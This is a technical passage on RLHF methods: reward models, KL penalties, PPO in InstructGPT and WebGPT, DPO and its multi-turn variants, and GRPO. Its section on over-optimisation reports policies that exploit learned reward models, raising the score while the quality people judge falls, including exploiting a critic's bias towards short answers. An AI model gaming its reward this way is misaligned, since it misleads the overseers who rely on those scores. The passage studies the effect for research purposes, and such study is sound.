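The action sets for games and text were similar in size. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens at each step, while OpenAI Five had between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions on average, depending on the character. The approach to exploration did change. OpenAI Five's objective included an *entropy bonus*, a small reward for spreading probability over many actions. Nakano and colleagues set this bonus to zero. They point out that it amounts to a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, and there is no particular reason to favor a uniform distribution over tokens. A KL penalty towards the pretrained model also stops the policy from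 collapsing onto a few outputs, without rewarding gibberish.

The reward became sparser with text because people judge a finished summary, so the reward model scores the whole text once and the steps before the last get no score. This would have made learning hard over 20,000 steps, but the story continuations in the 2019 work were 24 tokens long and the 2020 summaries were under 48. There was little reason to discount over such short episodes, and both projects set $\gamma=1$. Even $\gamma=0.999$ would have left the first token of a 48-token summary with 95% of the final score. Nakano and colleagues also used $\gamma=1$ and did not expect the choice to have mattered much, since their episodes had well under 1,000 steps. These results don't establish whether one undiscounted score is enough for an agent whose episodes run to 100,000 tokens.

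### Training a reward model on comparisons

PPO needs scores for millions of outputs, far more than people can rate. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million episodes per policy, so they trained a network to predict human judgements and used it to score PPO's outputs. They asked people to choose among outputs because people in early experiments found it hard to give consistent numerical ratings.

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

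$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model and $x$ the prompt. The network is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Training minimises the negative log-probability of the choices people made:

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

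Suppose the reward model gives two summaries scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference of 1 corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person will choose the higher-scored summary. If the person does, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the person chooses the other one, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes nearly three times as hard to narrow the gap. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

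The 2019 work asked each person to pick the best of four outputs and used the four-way version of this loss. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, but many of them share a response. When the researchers shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each response could appear in up to eight separate updates. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update solved the problem, and the network then had to process each response only once.

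### The reward for each token

The reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Without some restraint, PPO would move the policy towards whatever strange text the reward model happens to overrate. All four projects therefore added a KL penalty towards the reference model. With $\beta$ as the weight of the penalty and $T$ as the last token of the response, the reward for token $t$ is

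$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}r_\phi(x,y) & t=T\\ 0 & t<T\end{cases}$$

For example, a three-token answer might have a score of 1.5, with $\beta=0.1$. If the trained policy gives the three tokens 2, 1 and 1.5 times the probability that the reference model does, the penalties are 0.07, 0 and 0.04. The rewards are −0.07, 0 and 1.46, which add up to 1.39. A token that the policy makes less likely than the reference model does adds a small positive amount to the reward, but the penalty averaged over the policy's own outputs is never negative.

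PPO receives the penalty at every token, so it has a direct signal of which words were unusual. Because it receives the score only once, it uses the critic's forecasts to estimate which words contributed to that score. In the 2019 style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic, since labellers judged only style, such as whether the text was cheerful.

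The critic has to predict the sum of these rewards from any point in the text. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. both initialized it from the reward model. At the end of a response, the critic's task is nearly the same as the reward model's. But the reward model was not trained to make predictions from unfinished responses, so the critic learns to do that only during PPO.

Such a run keeps four networks in memory, and PPO trains only two of them. The table gives the sizes, in billions of parameters, of all four networks in the largest runs of two projects.

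| Network | Trained by PPO? | Summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | 6.7 | 175 |
| Reference model | No | 6.7 | 175 |
| Reward model | No | 6.7 | 6 |
| Critic | Yes | 6.7 | 6 |

The 2020 run had to hold 26.8 billion parameters in memory, about 170 times as many as OpenAI Five's single network. Ouyang and colleagues used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a critic. Their largest run paired a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter critic, so dropping the critic would have saved very little memory, while in the 2020 run it would have removed one of only two networks in training.

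### From story continuations to InstructGPT

The 2019 models did well on tasks that were easy to judge. After training on 5,000 human choices, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88% of comparisons for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Summarising went less well. Ziegler and colleagues called the models trained on 60,000 choices "smart copiers" because they skipped an article's preamble and then copied whole sentences. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some labellers had checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, which would mean that the fault lay in the human data rather than in PPO.

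Stiennon and colleagues responded by working much more closely with their labellers, who agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. They also collected labels in large batches instead of continuously during training. Their dataset has 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated such references. Part of this gain came from length, because the trained policies wrote longer summaries. After the researchers corrected for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy to the references about 65% of the time. Training that policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days.

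InstructGPT applied the same recipe to prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's interface. Labellers wrote demonstrations for supervised training and ranked outputs for the reward model. PPO then trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts, which needed no labels. Each episode was one prompt and one response. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt in 71%. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3.

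PPO also made the model worse at some standard tests, such as translation from French and reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by adding a term to the objective that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text. OpenAI Five didn't need such a term because it had no earlier abilities to lose.

The reward model predicted the choices of labellers in its training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which left little room for higher accuracy on ordinary outputs. These figures give little evidence of how accurate the model is on the unusual outputs that PPO searches for.

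### WebGPT, an early tool-using agent

WebGPT's episodes had many steps. At each step, the model received a written summary of the browser's state and replied with a command, such as a search, a click or an instruction to quote a passage from the page. The summary was its only memory of earlier steps. After at most 100 commands, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. A reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers and their references then scored the finished answer, but not the individual searches or clicks.

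In PPO, one time step was one completion of up to 64 tokens, usually a whole command, though clipping and the KL penalty still worked token by token. The advantage estimates used $\lambda=0.95$ per completion, so credit for the answer could extend back over many commands before becoming small. After every full episode, Nakano and colleagues added 15 short ones in which the model answered again from the same quotations. This roughly doubled sample efficiency, because answering accounted for slightly more of the variation in score than browsing, though it took far fewer steps.

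WebGPT also tested *best-of-n sampling*, which uses no reinforcement learning. This method runs the agent $n$ times on a question and keeps the answer with the highest reward-model score. Both PPO and best-of-64 started from the same 175-billion-parameter imitation model. People preferred the PPO-trained agent's answers to that model's in 58% of comparisons, and the best-of-64 answers in 68%. Combining the two methods added little to best-of-64 alone, so the final WebGPT agent did not use PPO. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

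Nakano and colleagues offer several possible reasons for this result. Sixty-four attempts can visit many more websites, and the choice among them is made after all are finished. The reward model was trained mostly on outputs from imitation and best-of-n, so its errors may have been easier for PPO to exploit. PPO also needs careful tuning and makes the policy's outputs less varied. Their experiments do not separate these causes. The comparison also did not equalize compute, because best-of-64 runs 64 browsing sessions for every question, while PPO's extra compute is used once, during training. An agent that sends emails or edits files cannot take 64 attempts and discard 63 of them, so this result gives less reason to avoid PPO for such an agent.

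### Over-optimising a learned reward

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train several summarisation policies against an early reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last. As the penalty weakened, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, and the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preferences. This is called *over-optimisation*, where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

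Measuring reward model overoptimisation with human judges would take a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score, which was not used in the optimisation.

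They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. Two formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In these formulas $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The $\alpha$ term is the early gain, and the $\beta$ term is the damage that later overtakes it. The PPO curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gold score equals $\beta d$. At $e$ times that distance, the policy has lost everything it gained. For PPO, a larger proxy left $\alpha$ about the same and lowered $\beta$. With $\alpha=1$, for example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d=2.7$ to $d=4.5$ and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

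Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score eventually falls mainly because optimisation carries the policy to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the proxy then goes on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Well-behaved random noise alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy were just the gold score plus such noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for favourable noise, but some of the gain would still be real. With equal amounts of noise and signal, half of it would be, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never turn downward.

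Other results from the same experiments bear on how to run PPO:

- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance.
- A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
- PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The divergence for best-of-n is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 3.2 for WebGPT's best-of-64, whereas its PPO run stopped at about 12. KL divergence is therefore a poor yardstick for comparing the two methods.
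- A KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending the run early would.

The last result counts against a main reason the earlier papers gave for the penalty, which was to limit over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their settings, and a penalty is still useful if it stops the policy before the gold score peaks. The penalty does not make the reward model harder to exploit, but retraining the model on fresh comparisons might. Under some simplifying assumptions, retraining it $k$ times during training adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score.

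The main weakness of the design is that the gold model is so similar to the proxies that they may share mistakes people would notice. The design also leaves out labellers' own errors, such as rewarding summaries for copying. All the tasks called for a single response, whereas agent tasks give a policy many more ways to go wrong.

Reward models have since grown larger and start from much better language models. The most direct recent evidence comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as

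$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further optimisation has nothing left to draw on and risks making the policy worse. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 40%, and doubling it would take a trillion.

This form fitted the measurements closely for all three proxy sizes, so larger reward models in that range followed the same pattern. However, the experiments used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the reference model's outputs rather than PPO. The proof also assumes that the comparisons are the only source of information about the reward. A pretrained reward model already encodes a good deal about what a helpful answer looks like before it is trained on comparisons, so the proof does not rule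 out that better pretraining raises the ceiling.

Aouad and colleagues did not compare old reward models with new ones, so their results cannot show whether the new ones resist exploitation for longer. The new ones seem unlikely to be immune, since the policy trained on the raw score of Li and colleagues' frozen critic, also from 2026, quickly exploited that critic's bias towards short answers.

Measurements also show that DPO is exposed to the same errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula above fits DPO and similar methods too, when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

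## Learning from preference pairs without a reward model

The InstructGPT recipe trains a reward model on human comparisons and then runs PPO against it. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, using one supervised loss. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argued that, under certain assumptions, the policy that minimises this loss is the one the InstructGPT recipe would produce if carried out perfectly. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

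### The argument for DPO

The argument needs four premises:

1. Human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so only differences in reward matter.
2. For any reward, the KL-penalised objective that PPO maximises has a known best policy.
3. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so a term that depends only on the prompt cancels.
4. The pairs cover the kinds of response that the trained policy will go on to produce.

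To find the best policy, write out the objective for one prompt and collect the terms:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\big)$$

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi_r$. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy gives the better answer a probability of 0.73 when $\beta=1$ and 0.88 when $\beta=0.5$. For real text, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could write, so nobody can compute it.

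DPO avoids the sum by solving for the reward. The result is the implicit-reward formula given earlier, with $C(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$. Subtracting the reward of the rejected response from that of the preferred one removes this term. Now put the trained policy in place of $\pi_r$. Let $u_w$ be the preferred response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and let $u_l$ be the same ratio for the rejected response. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the DPO loss:

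$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(\beta\log u_w-\beta\log u_l)\big]$$

Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

When $\beta$ is small, the policy must change a lot to express a preference. For a 73% preference, the two implicit rewards must differ by 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy therefore has to shift the odds between the responses by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The change per token can still be small, because making each of 200 tokens in the preferred response about 5% more likely is enough.

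### How far the premises hold

The Bradley–Terry model may not hold when the comparisons come from many people, as *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges before adopting it. If three equal groups of raters rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. But a reward model trained on these comparisons has the same problem, so this is not a reason to go back to PPO.

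The formula gives the best of all possible policies, but a real network may be unable to represent that policy, or training may stop before reaching it. Calculating the reward from the policy also requires the reference model to give every response a nonzero probability, since the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's is otherwise undefined.

The weakest premise is that the pairs cover the responses the policy might produce. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses in each pair. Suppose both responses start at a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.01. The preferred response's implicit reward is now higher by $\beta\ln5$, so the loss has fallen even though that response is half as likely as before. The 0.14 of probability that the pair lost has moved to responses that nobody compared.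 Rafailov and colleagues advise using the model that wrote the responses as the reference model or, if it is unavailable, first training a reference model to imitate the preferred responses. Both steps bring the policy closer to the data, but the loss still doesn't depend on responses outside the pairs.

### What happens outside the data

Xu and colleagues turned this weakness into the second half of their theorem, which holds that DPO's loss accepts some policies that PPO can never produce. Their example has three responses and a single comparison, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$:

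| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy with the lowest DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ the probabilities $a$ and $b$, DPO's loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. For any $\beta$, every policy with $b=0$ and $a>0$ minimises this loss, including one that nearly always chooses $y_3$. PPO's best policy never chooses $y_3$, because it rescales the reference probabilities and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero.

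The strict separation in the theorem depends on the zero reference probability. The usual output layer of a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so suppose the reference probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 instead. A reward model that rates $y_2$ far below the others, and $y_3$ above $y_1$ by $6.1\beta$, fits the one comparison perfectly. PPO with that reward model also arrives at roughly 0.1, 0 and 0.9. When no reference probability is zero, every policy corresponds to some reward function, and the two methods accept the same policies.

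DPO can make unseen responses more likely even when the reference model gives them a positive probability. Xu and colleagues found this when they trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated unseen responses too, but PPO kept their probabilities low. PPO samples such responses during training, so its KL penalty acts on them directly, whereas DPO never evaluates them.

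PPO also outperformed DPO in their larger experiments, though by varying margins. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, with the rest tied. On safety data, DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time when it started from a model trained on unrelated instructions, and 71.8% when that model had first been trained to imitate safe answers from the dataset. PPO gave safe answers at least 99.5% of the time from either starting point.

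The widest gap between PPO and DPO came in competitive programming, where a 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten. The model solved 15.2% of the CodeContests test problems after supervised training alone, 22.4% after further training with PPO, and none after training with DPO, when it began to write meaningless code. The zero looks more like a collapse in training than a measure of what DPO can do. PPO's reward came from a test suite, so its advantage cannot have come from a learned reward model.

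PPO needed careful tuning. On the introductory problems of another coding benchmark, APPS, a basic version with batches of 64 scored 18.0%, below the starting model's 38.6%. Normalising the advantages, enlarging the batches and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy raised the score to 44.4%. A repeated form of DPO scored 34.2%, so it would have appeared better than PPO if only the basic version had been tested.

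### Online DPO and the case for a separate reward model

Repeating DPO in this way addresses poor coverage. Ordinary DPO is *offline*, meaning it learns from a fixed set of pairs. An *online* method generates new responses with the current policy and trains on comparisons between them. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, a learned reward model labelled the new responses, and four rounds raised the share of safe answers from 71.8% to 99.9%. The answers remained much less helpful than PPO's. This version of DPO uses a reward model again but still needs no critic.

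It is surprising that a reward model helps at all, because it learns from the same comparisons as offline DPO and so cannot add any information about people's preferences. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods produce the same policy if training is exact and the policy and reward model can represent the same set of reward functions.

They then tested the prediction on summarisation with the Pythia family of open models. To rule out differences between PPO and DPO, they used DPO's loss for both the online and offline versions, with the same data, starting model and settings. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policies won more often than the offline ones. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without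 new human data.

Several explanations fit these results badly. Both versions used the same penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a difference in the penalty cannot fully explain the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that extra samples did not help merely by making the optimisation easier. Online training still improved the DPO policy when all the original pairs came from a single model, so the advantage did not depend on a varied dataset.

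Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging is often easier than producing. A judge of routes through a maze only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy that produces one has to choose the right turn at every junction. A network may therefore need fewer comparisons to learn an accurate judge than to learn a good policy. Online training then searches only among policies that are best for some simple judge, while offline DPO searches among all policies.

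Two measurements support this. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the size of the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. A reward model that scored whole responses also predicted unseen preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, although both started from the same network and used the same data. DPO's reward seems harder to learn because it is a sum of token log-ratios.

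The evidence still comes mostly from ruling out other explanations on one task. The hypothesis also predicts little benefit when judging an output is as hard as producing it, which may be the case for a research report whose every claim needs checking. A simple judge can also be wrong, and the over-optimisation experiments showed that training harder against a wrong judge makes the policy worse.

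Online DPO can also use people or a test suite, instead of a learned judge, to label the new pairs. These labels add information that the original comparisons did not contain. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained models that solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, checking only the final answers to label the pairs. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on school problems (GSM8K) and from 46.1% to 51.2% on competition problems (MATH). However, accurate labels on new pairs do not guarantee improvement. On APPS, Xu and colleagues' repeated DPO used a test suite for its labels and still fell below its starting model.

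### Preference pairs over several turns

An agent's episode contains tool outputs that the policy did not generate, and two episodes from the same task soon reach different states. Whether the unknown terms still cancel depends on the environment.

Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected reward obtainable from a state, after subtracting the KL penalty. With no discounting, the best policy satisfies

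$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r_t+\mathbb E\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]-V^*(s_t),$$

where the expectation is over the tool's possible replies. The right-hand side is a temporal-difference error averaged over those replies, which is why some methods read scores for single steps off such ratios. Adding up the turns of an episode gives

$$\sum_t r_t=V^*(s_0)+\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\sum_t\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb E\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]\Big).$$

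In a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible reply, so the last sum is zero. Two attempts at the same task share a starting state, so its value cancels. DPO's loss therefore remains valid for whole episodes, with each log-ratio summed over the agent's own tokens. The episodes can differ in length because the value after the final step is zero in both. *From r to Q* (2024) and *2D-DPO* (2024) derive this result for the case where each action is a single token and the environment only appends it to the text. Xiong and colleagues extend it to deterministic tools.

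*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that software tasks meet this condition. That is reasonable for a fixed test suite in an isolated container, but less so for a live search engine or a human user. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes unpredictable replies and irreversible actions as typical difficulties of training agents over many turns.

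When the environment's replies are random, the last sum measures the effect of luck. Suppose an agent can write either of two equally good search queries, and each has an even chance of returning useful pages. The next state is worth 0.9 with useful pages and 0.1 without them, or 0.5 on average. One episode gets useful pages and succeeds, with a reward of 1. The other doesn't get them and fails, with a reward of 0. Luck contributed +0.4 to the first episode and −0.4 to the second, so it accounts for 0.8 of the 1-point difference in reward. If the loss omits this sum, the whole difference is attributed to what the agent wrote.

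Over many pairs, these errors partly average out because each query is lucky equally often, but not when one query is riskier than another. For example, a query that earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing has a higher average reward than one that always earns 0.8. But it loses nine comparisons out of ten, so DPO trains the model to avoid it.

Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating the luck term by sampling and adding it to the loss as a margin. This would correct the error in principle, but it requires estimating $V^*$ partway through an episode, which is close to the function of the critic that DPO was meant to remove.

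### ETO, DMPO and SDPO

The simplest response is to treat the whole episode as one long answer. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) does this with exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), which first trains a model to imitate expert episodes. The model then attempts the same tasks, and ETO pairs each attempt with the expert's episode, using the environment's final reward to decide which is better. It discards ties, applies DPO's loss to the summed log-ratios and can repeat the cycle with new attempts. This is exactly the loss derived above if the environment is deterministic, but ETO does not correct for the effect of chance on the reward when it isn't.

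Song and colleagues tested it with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on online shopping (WebShop), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld). Expert episodes averaged about 5, 14 and 10 turns, respectively. The scores below are average rewards out of 100, and those for ScienceWorld and ALFWorld are on new task variations.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
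|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Imitation with added successful attempts | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

Learning from failures clearly helped more than adding successes. The comparison with PPO is less informative because the fall from 67.2 to 29.1 suggests that PPO training broke down, much as Xu and colleagues' untuned version did on code. ETO also kept learning from the expert episodes, whereas PPO used them only to train its starting model.

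*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (DMPO; Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the single-turn formula at every turn, with only the immediate reward in the exponent. Each state then has its own normalising term $Z(s_t)$, and these terms do not cancel between two episodes that pass through different states. The sum above avoids this problem because $V^*$ includes later rewards and cancels from one turn to the next.

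DMPO instead changes what the KL penalty measures. It compares the *occupancy measures* of the two policies, meaning how often each policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there. One constant $Z$ normalises the whole distribution, so it no longer depends on the state. But it still enters once per turn, and without discounting a five-turn success and an eight-turn failure would leave three copies of it. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each episode's total by a discounted version of its length. The resulting loss gives turn $t$ of an episode with $T$ turns the weight

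$$\phi(t,T)=\gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the three actions in the earlier search example (search, read and answer) would have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.30. Shi and colleagues concede that no loss can exactly optimise the objective in every multi-turn environment, and describe theirs as a good approximation.

In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue that DMPO counts the discount factor twice, because the occupancy measure already contains it. They also argue that nothing in the preference model justifies dividing by length, which replaces a comparison of totals with a comparison of averages. Their method, segment-level DPO, makes the constants cancel by comparing segments with the same number of turns.

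Their derivation has a gap too. An episode reaches a later turn only through the earlier ones, so the later turn's occupancy measure also contains the probabilities of the earlier actions. With these included, the turns of a three-turn segment have weights of 3, 2 and 1, whereas SDPO's loss weights them equally. Equal weights match the deterministic result, but Ma and colleagues train agents for conversation, where the other speaker's replies are random.

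How SDPO chooses its training data may matter more than its proof. GPT-4o finds the turn where a poor conversation went wrong, and the agent generates five new continuations from that turn. If the best one is better than the original, GPT-4o selects the part responsible for the improvement, and SDPO pairs it with an equally long part of the original. This leaves out the pleasantries and harmless turns that a comparison of whole conversations would penalize.

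The test was SOTOPIA, a benchmark of negotiation and other social tasks, scored from 0 to 10 on how fully the agent achieves its goal. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 agent talked to a copy of itself, it scored 7.81 after imitation alone, 7.95 with single-turn DPO, 8.29 with ETO, 8.28 with DMPO and 8.56 with SDPO. The ranking was similar with GPT-4o as the partner, but the gap between ETO and SDPO shrank to 0.11. Each result comes from one test run, and GPT-4o both selected the training segments and rated the conversations.

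Pairs of segments with unequal lengths gave worse results, and training collapsed when the rejected segment was two turns longer than the preferred one. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the constants that don't cancel. Another possible cause is that training lowers the probability of more text when the rejected segment is longer, which can damage the agent's writing in general.

The evidence that DMPO outperforms ETO is also weak. In Shi and colleagues' main comparison, DMPO scored 0.701 on WebShop against ETO's 0.698, and 0.617 against 0.611 on new ScienceWorld tasks. Its lead was larger on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, at 0.724 against 0.685. DMPO held up better than DPO when the rejected episodes were long and full of repeated actions. The PPO scores in the same comparison come from Song and colleagues' paper, so they are not a second test of PPO.

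### Recent uses for agents

DPO remains in use for agents, often with pairs built more carefully than ETO's. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) applies it to dialogues in which an assistant may have to ask for missing details before calling a tool. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use it as the final training stage for a 30-billion-parameter agent that has already imitated 30,395 verified episodes. They restore the environment to a chosen point in an episode, sample alternative decisions and continue the episode from each one. A program checks the results, and DPO trains only on the turns where the alternatives differ.

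Restoring the environment gives both decisions the same starting state, so the normalising term cancels as it does when two responses share a prompt. Luck in the later steps can still mislabel a decision. DPO raised the agent's score from 85.1 to 88.2 on τ²-bench, from 60.6 to 62.8 on the multi-turn part of BFCL and from 52.8 to 56.2 on MCP-Atlas, all tests of tool use. Imitation training had already produced most of the improvement, including a rise from 52.4 to 85.1 on τ²-bench. This approach suits simulated systems that a developer can save and reload, but many live services don't allow that.

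*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with Flow-GRPO, a form of GRPO for tool-using agents. The agent makes four attempts at each question, and DPO learns from the best and worst. The table shows accuracy in per cent on search questions (Bamboogle), general assistant tasks (GAIA) and competition mathematics (AIME 2024).

| Training method | Bamboogle | GAIA | AIME 2024 |
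|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 69.6 | 33.1 | 40.0 |
| DPO on whole episodes | 61.6 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
| With matched steps added | 76.0 | 36.2 | 43.3 |
| With extra weight on hard pairs | 81.6 | 41.7 | 50.0 |

Whole-episode DPO did worse than Flow-GRPO on all three tests, even with fresh pairs. It outperformed Flow-GRPO only after Truong and colleagues also compared similar steps within the two episodes of each pair, and it improved again when they gave more weight to pairs that the policy still ordered wrongly. Their scoring rule also favours attempts with fewer steps and tool calls, so the training loss is not the only difference from Flow-GRPO.

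The same paper proves that GRPO and DPO are closely related. With pass-or-fail rewards and no clipping, GRPO's gradient is an average over every pairing of a successful attempt with a failed one, and each pairing pushes the policy in the same direction as DPO would. GRPO weights all pairings in a group equally, while DPO gives more weight to those ranked in the wrong order. Truong and colleagues present DPO as less computationally demanding because it avoids repeated sampling from the current policy. Their own method loses this advantage because it samples four new attempts for every question.

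## Policy optimisation without a critic

Unlike DPO, GRPO keeps an explicit reward and removes only the critic. It uses the average reward of several attempts as the baseline. Lambert calls it the "go-to algorithm" for reinforcement learning on language models.

### The argument, and where agents weaken it

**Premise 1:** A critic takes up about as much memory as the policy.

**Premise 2:** Critics of language models predict badly, so relying on their forecasts biases the training signal.

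**Premise 3:** The average reward of several attempts at the same prompt is a good enough baseline.

**Conclusion:** Developers should drop the critic and sample several attempts per prompt.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gave Premise 1 as its main reason for the method. Using a critic about as large as the policy is more a convention than a necessity, since InstructGPT's largest run used a far smaller one.

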